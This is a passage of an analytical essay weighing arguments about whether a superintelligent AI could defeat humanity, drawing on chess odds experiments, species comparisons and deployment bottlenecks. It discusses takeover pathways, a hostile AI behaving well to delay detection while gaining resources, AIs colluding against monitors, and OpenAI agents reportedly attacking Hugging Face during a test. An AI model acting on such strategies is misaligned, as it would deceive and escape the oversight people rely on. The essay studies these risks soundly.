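Some of the inputs have changed since 2022. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As head of Anthropic, he should know what hardware is on order, but he also has an interest in persuading people that his products will be powerful. One million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking in a year as 10 million to 100 million people. The expected date is now nine years earlier and the number of copies is lower, but the higher speed may make up for much of the difference. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* thought the two changes were linked, because if powerful AI arrives soon, companies will have had less time to build computers and could run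 only millions, or at best tens of millions, of copies.

Prices at the end of 2026 suggest that running even a million copies would be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, one copy would cost about $96,000 a year and a million would cost $96 billion a year. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost nearly $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. These figures are rough because the price includes the seller's profit, a thief wouldn't pay it, and computing may become much cheaper. But they suggest that a population of hundreds of millions was still well out of reach.

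Adding more AIs also doesn't produce proportionally more results. A hundred million researchers waiting for the same experiment finish no sooner than a hundred would. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Karnofsky's best argument compares a large population of AIs to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about those people, and he thinks we should worry about the AIs for the same reason. This seems right, but the argument still needs the premise, because his AIs have to turn a different advantage, a greater quantity of thinking, into control.

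### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering, but doubt that it will gain much of an advantage in long-range strategy. An elaborate model of the atmosphere forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but for a day six months from now it does no better than the seasonal average. They think the same is true of economies and politics, where huge numbers of people react to one another. If so, an AI engineer would be worth much more than an AI chief executive, and a hostile AI's twenty-year plan might be no better than a person's.

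Barak and Edelman add that such a planner would be hard to train. Suppose, for illustration, an AI learns by trial and error, gets a reward only at the end of a task, and has a 5% chance of hitting a dead end at every step. It would reach the reward in 36% of 20-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks, which leaves it very little to learn from. When they wrote, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could keep up an attack on a simulated company for 15 hours, given only a general goal. That is a large advance, but nowhere near the years they had in mind.

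Most pathways, however, require little foresight. Breaking into a network is more like engineering than statesmanship, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at engineering. An AI could also prepare for a future it can't predict, since money and spare copies of itself would be useful in nearly any future. One of their readers pointed out that it would need only one plan to work. Their argument does count against stories in which an AI steers world politics for decades through a chain of subtle moves. Their main answer to the threat of a quick attack is that people would have powerful AI too.

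### Experiments, factories and spare parts

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. Somebody has to run experiments, many of which will give contradictory results, and then run more.

How much this would slow an AI depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, a project takes it

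$$T = \frac{T_{\text{thinking}}}{s} + T_{\text{waiting}}$$

If a project would take people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need just over five years. If only one of the ten years was waiting, it would need about 13 months. Thinking even faster would hardly help in either case, because almost all the remaining time is waiting.

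Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would spend less time waiting. According to Kraus, they expect it to use simulations, extract far more from existing data, design things with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Nobody knows how many experiments a superintelligence could skip, but if better choices eliminated four fifths of them, the five years in the example would become one. Kraus agrees that the time savings could be very large, but doubts that they would make inventions such as microscopic self-copying factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

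The evidence up to the end of 2026 shows a similar divide. AI has made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and software, where the work is almost all thinking. A computer can often check a proof or test a program in moments, and a failed attempt wastes very little. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Experts with newer models might do much better, but they would still have to wait just as long for cells to grow.

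Factories and supplies would also limit an AI. Without people to run it, the electricity grid might fail within days. One answer is that the AI could start again with very little. With a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, it might be able to scavenge more chips and panels and run more copies of itself. Solar panels can last thirty years. Eventually the AI might make its own chips with electron beams, which draw circuits far too slowly to be profitable but need much simpler machines than chipmakers use. All of this assumes that the robots could repair each other and that no surviving people found them first.

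Most people who debate this agree that an AI could eventually manage without humanity, but they disagree about whether that would take weeks or years. The difference matters a great deal for defence, because an AI that needs a year to build up supplies would probably have to spend it in data centres that people can watch. Disease is the most worrying exception. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker needs no factory to make enough of it, although somebody would still have to develop and test it.

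### Slow deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different kind of delay. They expect laws, habits and organisations to hold back AI's effects even if AI itself improves quickly. In slides for a talk on their essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to social change into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, some people adopt those products early, and finally everyone else adapts. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their expectation that the transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

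A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives examples of slow adoption. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

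The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in response that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and become so capable that these limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that they conclude too quickly from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, since AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still end up very different from those of earlier technologies.

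A bigger problem here is that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe how willing customers adopt a product. A hostile AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise before it breaks into their computers. According to the guide, their thesis includes the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small counterexample, since OpenAI agents carried it out while taking a test.

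Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, since AI did better than professional canvassers. But the donors were giving away part of a small windfall, and many may have been glad to.

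Slow deployment matters most where the AI depends on people giving it power. It would delay the quiet handover of decisions to AI and the spread of robots, but it would do much less to delay a cyberattack.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided people. They argue that by the time an AI with long-term plans of its own could threaten the world, people would have powerful AI tools that carry out limited tasks and have no such plans. These tools might help programmers prove mathematically that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast models could continuously check a stronger AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. AI as Normal Technology goes further, claiming that AI doesn't seem particularly hard to control even if its goals are wrong.

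If these defences were good enough, they would weaken every pathway at once, because the premise concerns a superintelligence's advantage over others. That advantage might not be large enough if the defenders were nearly as capable as the superintelligence.

Karnofsky grants that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about dangerous technology. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks it fails if the AIs are willing to work together against us, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with people. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This looks like the most important disagreement about the premise. It depends on whether people can build capable AIs that stay loyal enough to be useful, and comparing the intelligence of AIs and people can't settle that.

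Loyal AIs would face the same bottlenecks as hostile ones. A defender's AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it and make billions of doses, while the disease spread by itself. Software is easier to defend, because a company can release a patch within hours. But many hospitals and small firms are slow to install patches, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring would hold back the defence too. The defenders' AI also has to be good enough, and nobody knows whether being a few months behind a superintelligence, as open-weight models are behind the leading models on cyber tasks, would be fatal.

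### Delay and defeat

Only two of these objections, if correct, would directly weaken every pathway. One is that thinking much better than people is impossible or brings little further benefit. The other is that defenders will have AI that is loyal and nearly as capable. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range planning weaken only the pathways that need it. Patel's argument about authority makes a sudden seizure of power less likely, but does not rule out people putting AIs in charge.

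Bottlenecks and slow deployment mostly delay an AI, and whether the delay saves anybody depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of discovering a hostile AI's plans and stopping it. The AI would have a 95% chance of lasting one month, a 54% chance of lasting a year, and less than a 5% chance of lasting five years. A long enough delay could therefore give people time to stop an AI that was capable of winning eventually.

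The chance that the AI is discovered in any given month depends on what it has to do while it waits. Ordering equipment, running experiments and hiring people all leave traces. An AI that only waits for companies to build its robots may leave none, in which case the main risk of a five-year delay is that a rival acts first.

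## Chess as a measure of the gap

In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program that plays far better than any human. Anyone can predict that the child will lose, even though she can't predict the program's moves. If she could, she could play them herself and would be just as strong.

Yudkowsky calls this mixture of ignorance about the moves and confidence about the result *Vingean uncertainty*. He named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors can't predict exactly what a character much cleverer than themselves would do. The "easy calls" and "hard calls" mentioned earlier are based on the same idea.

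The idea has limits even in games. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple for extra intelligence to help. We are confident about Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games. Superintelligences have no such record, so the prediction about them depends on how much a real conflict would resemble chess.

### From ratings to chances

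Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A beginner might be rated 800, a master is about 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is around 2850. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%, and one with an 800-point lead about 99%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

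titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied this to himself. He is the physicist who investigated nanotechnology, and also a casual chess player with a rating of about 1100. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so he was 2,449 points behind, which gives an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. He calls this his chance of victory, but the formula only predicts a score. One draw in every 650,000 games would produce the same score without a single win.

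Nobody can check a number like this, because titotal would need about 36 years to play 1.3 million games at a hundred a day. He also estimated his own rating by converting his online ratings with an online calculator, and an error of 100 points would change the answer by a factor of about 1.8. Stockfish's rating comes from playing other engines. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* puts the newer Stockfish 17 at 3640 and notes that this may be an underestimate.

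titotal suspects that across such a large rating gap, his real chance of winning is much lower than the formula implies, and is roughly his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* similarly argues that in team video games, multiplying the odds at each step up the ratings probably understates the best players' advantage, because they have got rid of the weaknesses that an average team could exploit.

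Yudkowsky's comparison of humanity to a ten-year-old also assumes that a superintelligence would be very far ahead. Carlsen is only about 700 points below Stockfish 14, so the formula gives him an expected score of nearly 2%, or about one draw in 28 games. The gap between titotal and Carlsen is two and a half times as large. But Carlsen would still lose almost every game, so even a much smaller gap than the comparison assumes would be bad for humanity if the two sides started equal.

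### An extra queen

In an *odds game*, the stronger side starts with pieces missing. Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, which gives each side 39 points at the start, not counting the king. In 2023 titotal tested how much extra material he needed to beat Stockfish 14. He played it at the highest level on the website Lichess, where it searched 22 moves deep with one second per move.

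| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points, titotal to Stockfish | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | titotal lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | He lost, won, lost and won |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | He lost about 20 games before his first draw, and needed about 30 more to win one |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | He lost every one of a few games |

titotal's method with the extra queen was simple. He tried not to leave pieces undefended, and he traded pieces whenever he could. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, a lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18, so the player with the queen goes from having 30% more material to having 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. He later gave it more time and let it search deeper, and still won easily.

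An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference.

The formula predicts a 90% score for a player about 380 points stronger than Stockfish, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 rating points to titotal. It was worth far less to him as a child, when he often lost to his father despite having an extra queen. Titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master, the next title down, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players blunder so many pieces that starting with one more makes little difference, which suggests that extra resources only help people who know how to use them.

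titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answered that he could beat Stockfish with an extra queen. This is a good reply to Miles's general rule. Predicting the winner without knowing the moves is only easy if you also know how strong each side's starting position is, and people can be badly wrong about that. One reader who guessed the results in advance had given titotal a 1% chance with the extra queen.

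### An engine that expects mistakes

Many readers objected that Stockfish is bad at odds games. It chooses its moves assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. That works well from an equal position, but with a queen missing, nearly every move loses against perfect play. Stockfish then tends to pick the move that is least bad against a perfect opponent, even if an ordinary person would find that move easy to answer.

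Suppose a chess engine must choose between two moves that both lose against perfect play (the figures here are invented). The first loses slowly, and a human opponent would go on to win 95% of the time. The second loses at once to a single clever reply but wins if the opponent misses it, which people do 60% of the time. An engine designed for opponents who reply perfectly would choose the first move and win at most 5% of its games, while one designed for opponents who make mistakes would choose the second and win 60%.

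Kaufman adds that most engines were never designed to evaluate positions in which one side is missing a queen, so their evaluations of such positions are often worthless. Sadler, another grandmaster, says that keeping the position tense matters more in odds chess than playing the best moves, and that the side with fewer pieces often has to give up even more of them to get a chance of winning.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, and Joshi varied how many positions Leela examined before each move.

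| Positions examined per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela improved for a while and then got worse. As it searched longer, it found better replies for its opponent, and eventually it avoided setting traps that a real opponent would have fallen into. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's expected replies after a set number of tries but keeps looking for better moves for Leela. Against people online, the method made Leela's odds-playing versions about 150 rating points stronger.

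One of these versions, Leela Queen Odds, plays without a queen. Kaufman runs it and adjusts its settings. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by Kaufman and a colleague, the team trains such engines by having Leela play between 100,000 and 500,000 games with pieces missing, mostly against programs that imitate human players. Leela learns from these games which good moves people tend to overlook. However, Kaufman (2025) writes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that Leela has to assume such weak replies that it sometimes makes a simple blunder and loses quickly.

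#### Results against strong players

Leela's results are far better than Stockfish's, and against far stronger players. Kaufman reports that the grandmaster Nikita Petrov, playing Black, won only 21 of his 115 games against Leela without its queen. In a post that Restrepo (2025) quotes in the same forum thread, Kaufman describes a short match with Jaan Ehlvest, who was once fifth in the world. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports on Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess alive. The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

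| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Leela's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Petrov, 2025 | 79 wins, 15 draws, 21 losses |
| Queen | Ehlvest, three-minute games, July 2025 | 3 wins, 1 loss |
| Queen, in exchange for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster, three-minute games plus a second a move, March 2026 | Lost by 14 to 20 |
| Rook | Nakamura, three-minute games plus two seconds a move, 2025 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
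| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly at the same speed, 2025 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, 90-minute games, November 2025 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Nakamura also lost a match with an extra knight by 14 to 2, and drew a very short one with an extra queen.

Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half over 30 games against Leela, and strong players tried for days. Leela scored more than 86% in roughly the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second a move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Xiong came out ahead. Kaufman is reporting on his own project and has an obvious interest in its success, but he publishes many results that count against it.

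In the slow games in Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, counting each draw as half a point. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player 155 points stronger than the opposition, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Against the top grandmasters at fast speeds, it had performed like one rated 2909. Giving people more time therefore lowered its performance rating by nearly 600 points, though Leela played quickly in both cases.

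The people who won in Jerusalem needed their thinking time. Lichess's accuracy score compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some people lost with more than 90%. Like titotal, the winners simplified the position before they made a serious mistake.

Extra time helps at queen odds too. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to Leela Queen Odds at fast speeds and beats it at slower ones. By December 2025 he thought a player needed a rating of about 2400, almost international master strength, to break even in fast games. If extra time were again worth about 600 points, a player would need about 1800 to break even in slow games. This is a rough guess, but it is still 700 points above titotal's rating. One reader offered to bet that titotal couldn't get anywhere near a 90% win rate against Leela.

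titotal was right that enough extra material can beat a much more skilful opponent. But his experiment greatly underestimated how much he needed, because Stockfish wasn't trying to exploit his weaknesses. The estimate has also changed quickly. Joshi writes that before 2023 even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. Two years later, Leela was beating most of the world's best players at fast speeds without a rook. Anyone who measures how large an advantage people need against today's AI should expect the answer to rise, though chess can't tell us how far.

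### How the world differs from chess

Chess players can see the whole board, follow fixed rules, start with equal forces and have no allies. None of this would be true of a conflict between people and an AI.

Secrecy mostly favours the AI. A chess player knows there is a game and can see the opponent's pieces, but people might not know that an AI was working against them. One of titotal's readers pointed out that catching a deceptive AI is itself a contest of intelligence. But people have secrets too, and an AI couldn't work out where every nuclear submarine was just by thinking harder. Hidden information and luck also make single contests less predictable. A beginner can win one hand of poker against a champion, but would be very unlikely to win one game of chess against Stockfish. So even if an AI's advantage in skill were as large as Stockfish's, its chance of winning one real conflict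 could be much lower than the Elo formula suggests.

Open-ended rules probably favour the AI as well. titotal himself thinks that new technology, betrayal and a much larger choice of strategies all help the more intelligent side. Chess also makes a fast player wait for its opponent to move, whereas an AI could act many times before people finished discussing its first action. This might matter a lot, since Leela did much worse against people who had time to think. But people, unlike chess players, may be able to switch their opponent off.

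Allies could help either side. Humanity has billions of people and perhaps some loyal AIs, but they have to agree on what to do. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* compares the contest to a football match between a crowd of children and Lionel Messi. A well-organised crowd could block the goal, but the children would be in trouble if Messi could copy himself or bribe some of their players. An AI might be able to do both.

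Practice also complicates the comparison. Leela learned to play without a queen by doing it hundreds of thousands of times, and its opponents practised too. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said earlier games against Leela Queen Odds had helped him. A real conflict might happen only once, so an AI that needed Leela's kind of practice to overcome a shortage of resources would probably perform more like Stockfish. But people can adapt to a new handicap without so much training. titotal started trading pieces as soon as he had an extra queen, and a human master knows to set traps when playing without a queen. A superintelligence should by definition be better than people at adjusting its strategy.

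The unequal start is the difference that most favours people. Humanity would begin with the armies, the power stations and the chip factories, while the AI would depend on people for its electricity. That is a much bigger advantage than a queen, and titotal notes that an AI would find it hard to use its intelligence to stop a missile already heading for the building that houses its computers. The advantage could shrink, though, because an AI could use the data centres it captured, whereas captured chess pieces leave the board.

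titotal's hopeful case also requires people to discover the AI early, while they still have nearly all the pieces. In chess, both players know when the game starts. An AI could behave well and put off the conflict, as described earlier, while its owners kept handing it more pieces.

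## Comparisons with other species

Unlike a chess game, competition between species has no rules, and neither side agrees to take part. Humans and gorillas share ancestors that lived about ten million years ago. Whether any gorillas survive this century now depends far more on what people do with the forests where gorillas live than on anything the gorillas do.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the *gorilla problem*. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he points out that the gorillas' ancestors created the human lineage by accident, and asks how gorillas feel about that now. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he says it doesn't take a genius to see that making something smarter than yourself might be a problem, and adds that Alan Turing was lecturing about it in 1951.

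The argument is forceful because the biological difference between humans and other apes looks so small. Gorillas and humans share almost 98% of their genes, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2024). Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, a real but hardly overwhelming difference. People wanted farmland, timber and sometimes meat, and did not set out to defeat the other apes, so the comparison fits an indifferent AI at least as well as a malicious one.

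Yudkowsky's version in TIME was "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens". *Australopithecus* was an upright African ape that died out about two million years ago, with a brain not much bigger than a chimp's. Unlike gorillas, it never met modern humans, so this is a thought experiment, and the result depends on which humans are fighting. A modern army would win easily. A dozen people from 200,000 years ago, with spears and fire, would probably win too, but it is harder to predict "a total loss" for *Australopithecus* in that fight.

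### The village idiot and Einstein

The gorilla problem leaves open how much more intelligent than people an AI could become. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky addresses this with a drawing he used in lectures. In everyday life, he writes, people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In his drawing, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit towards the left, the last two almost touching, and the line continues to the right of Einstein.

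Yudkowsky's reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks", while either of them differs far more in design from a chimp. Like Bensinger, he thinks human brains are badly suited to science, since they evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the drawing in 2006 and left him speechless by saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky admits that he got his idea of the far right of the line from science fiction, and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

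If the two men are as close as the drawing shows, an AI that has taken decades to reach the first should pass the second soon afterwards. Scott Alexander found this convincing and gave the board game Go as an example in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol. But his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discusses evidence against the prediction, collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Even Go programs had improved fairly gradually until that last jump.

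One of Alexander's explanations was that harmful mutations might make people vary a lot, since breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse without teaching anyone how to improve it. Another was that brains may not be built for chess, so a bad player is like a child whose powerful gaming computer will only run Minecraft, and who has to build her calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A third was that Hofstadter was right and the human range really is enormous. Brain volume is a crude measure, but it gives this idea some support. In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, and the smallest brain was only 550 larger than a big chimp's.

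A wide human range would give people more warning, because an AI would take longer to cross it. But Alexander also saw that if evolution opened up such a large lead over chimps in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. The crossing time also varies by field, and the cyber tests described earlier included one very abrupt jump between models. The drawing is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will surpass people, but Yudkowsky seems right on the more basic point that there is no obvious reason for the line to stop just after Einstein.

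The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that there is much room above the best humans, at least in chess. He writes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that a beginner starts at a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Most of the scale would then lie within the human range. But Stockfish 17 is already rated above that supposed maximum, though engine and human ratings aren't exactly comparable, and even the gap between Carlsen and 3600 is large enough that he would be expected to lose.

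### A step that happens only once

Vinding's larger objection is that the comparison with chimps gets the source of human power wrong. Chimps have better working memory than individual people and can beat them at some maze video games. People's advantage is that they can learn language, learn from one another and cooperate. Over time, these abilities produced two things that chimps lack almost entirely: symbolic language that can express scientific ideas, and technology that each generation improves.

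Vinding calls each of these a "zero-to-one" difference. Physicists can already predict where the planets will be, so a superintelligence could make those predictions a little more accurate, but it couldn't repeat the move from no physics to some. He thinks the same applies to biology and economics.

The timing fits his account. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 200,000 years ago, took up farming about 12,000 years ago and began writing about 5,000 years ago. The species therefore went without farming for roughly 94% of its history, and larger brains don't explain the change. The writer David Chapman, whom a reader quotes under the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and probably exaggerates when he claims that humans were no more powerful than chimps for hundreds of thousands of years. Another reader there points out that early humans already depended on cooking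 and grinding their food, which they had to learn from each other. The same reader recommends the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. It has many examples of European explorers who had the same brains as the local hunter-gatherers but got into serious trouble where the locals managed well, because the explorers lacked the right knowledge.

If power comes from accumulated knowledge, even a brilliant machine might achieve very little without it. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with the culture that took humanity thousands of years to build. They could also add to it quickly, because an AI that learns something useful could pass it to every copy in minutes. This may only be a faster version of what people do, but the speed might be enough to make AIs powerful.

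People might understand a superintelligence and still be unable to stop it. Vinding argues persuasively that a superintelligence would not baffle people as thoroughly as people baffle chimps, because people have general theories of computation, competition and growth that would apply to it. But a chess player who fully understands the rules, and perhaps how Stockfish works, still loses to it. Vinding mainly argues against the idea that a single AI will suddenly leap ahead of everyone by itself, and he writes that his points are "by no means a case for complacency".

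### Universal reasoners

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, doesn't think there is a further step in intelligence that people can't imagine, in the way that chimps can't imagine physics. Humans seem to be *universal learners* in DragonGod's sense, meaning minds that can learn to compute anything computable if they have enough time and somewhere to write things down. Some ideas are too big for human working memory, but a pencil or a laptop solves that problem. No learner can be more than universal, so on this view a superintelligence would amount to a very clever person with more speed, more memory and a longer attention span.

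DragonGod also suspects that extra speed brings less than people expect. Planning often means searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at every step there are $10^d$ plans of $d$ steps. A mind that works a million times as fast can examine a million times as many plans, which sounds impressive but extends its view by only six steps:

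$$10^6 \times 10^d = 10^{d+6}$$

This calculation applies to blind search. A good player immediately ignores most moves, and an AI might be better at knowing what to ignore. If it could narrow the ten options at each step to the two that matter, considering a million plans would let it look about 20 steps ahead instead of six.

Other readers attacked the idea of universality. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, or a person with an IQ of 80 or 90, and where the line falls and why. If there is no sharp line, a mind could be more universal than the cleverest human. Another asked which part of the argument a chimp couldn't have made about ants, shortly before humans arrived and took over the world. DragonGod called the chimp question a powerful intuition pump but remained "utterly unconvinced".

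None of this needs to be settled, because the length of "enough time" matters in a conflict. If an AI works something out in a week and people would need a century, it hardly helps that they could have understood it eventually. DragonGod later conceded that an AI able to follow many trains of thought at once might solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would occupy human scientists for centuries. That would be a difference of degree, but such differences can be very large, like the difference in speed between a bicycle and a fighter jet.

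### Clever animals that don't rule

The relationship between humans and chimps is only one case, and other pairs of species look quite different. Chimps are presumably much cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards sometimes kill them. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a place controls it.

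Brain measurements suggest the same thing. The *encephalization quotient* compares an animal's brain with the size one would expect for its body. Humans score about 7.5, dolphins 4, chimps 2.5 and mice 0.5. Dolphins are a long way ahead of most of what they meet in the sea, and they don't run it. (Having no hands can't help.)

Intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, such as being able to build on earlier inventions or to make weapons better than teeth. Below that threshold, even a large lead in intelligence would bring little control. The post calls it "a genuinely open question" whether a similar divide will separate people from AI. Advocates who use the gorilla analogy assume either that there is another threshold or that, past the first one, every further gain in intelligence brings more control.

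### Mosquitoes, rats and pigeons

Some species have done very well despite human opposition. A reader commenting on The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. People would love to eradicate it but are nowhere near succeeding. Rats, pigeons and poison ivy are still here too. The reader concludes that some gaps in intelligence matter a great deal while others just as large don't, so the gap between people and a superintelligence needs its own argument.

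Part of the explanation is lack of effort. People have never seriously tried to exterminate pigeons, and the same commenter complains that humanity is sabotaging its own fight against viruses. When people tried hard to eradicate smallpox, they succeeded through vaccination. They also hunted the passenger pigeon from billions to none, though they were hunting it for other reasons. Altering mosquitoes' genes may eventually eradicate malaria. A superintelligence that could coordinate its copies might not have humanity's trouble agreeing on a plan and sticking to it.

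Size and breeding speed probably explain more. If an attack killed 99.9% of a population, mosquitoes that multiplied tenfold in each two-week generation would recover their old numbers in six weeks. Human survivors who doubled their numbers in each 25-year generation would need about 250 years. These growth rates are illustrative, but large, slow-breeding animals have been the easiest for people to push towards extinction, and humans are much more like gorillas than mosquitoes in this respect. However, as RAND's researchers pointed out, humans are more numerous, widespread and adaptable than gorillas.

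The survival of mosquitoes does show a limit on intelligence, since people know a great deal about them but can't reach every puddle where they breed. But mosquitoes have kept only their existence. Genetic Literacy Project's *Is human intelligence an evolutionary dead end?* quotes the animal researcher Gregg, who argues that other species flourish without anything like human thought. That is true, but rats and pigeons have no say in whether people build a city or abandon it. The success of these species is relevant to extinction, but it is no reason to worry less about permanent loss of control, another of the three sizes of harm described at the start.

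### Why people don't trade with ants

Unlike gorillas, which can't negotiate over their forest, people can talk. But when someone suggests that an AI might trade with humanity instead of destroying it, the reply is often that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) asked why people don't trade with ants.

She thinks ants could do useful work for people, contrary to the usual assumption that they have nothing people want. They could clean the insides of pipes, guard crops from other insects or carry glue into cracks too small for a finger, and people can't force them to do any of this. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might pay them for a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. From the rate at which meat ants strip a dead bandicoot, she estimates that a colony of this size could move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor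 of a small cafeteria.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't propose a deal to them, and they might not remember it five minutes later. Even "leave the house and we won't poison you" would benefit both sides. An AI could propose such a deal to people and they would understand it, so the comparison with ants doesn't rule out trade between people and an AI. Grace concedes, however, that people may eventually be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us.

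Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee a fair exchange. People and dogs understand each other reasonably well, but people own dogs, decide which of them breed, and sometimes put them down.

#### When the weaker side has something to sell

The economic law of comparative advantage offers a reason for hope, because it holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia, the more efficient country, needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

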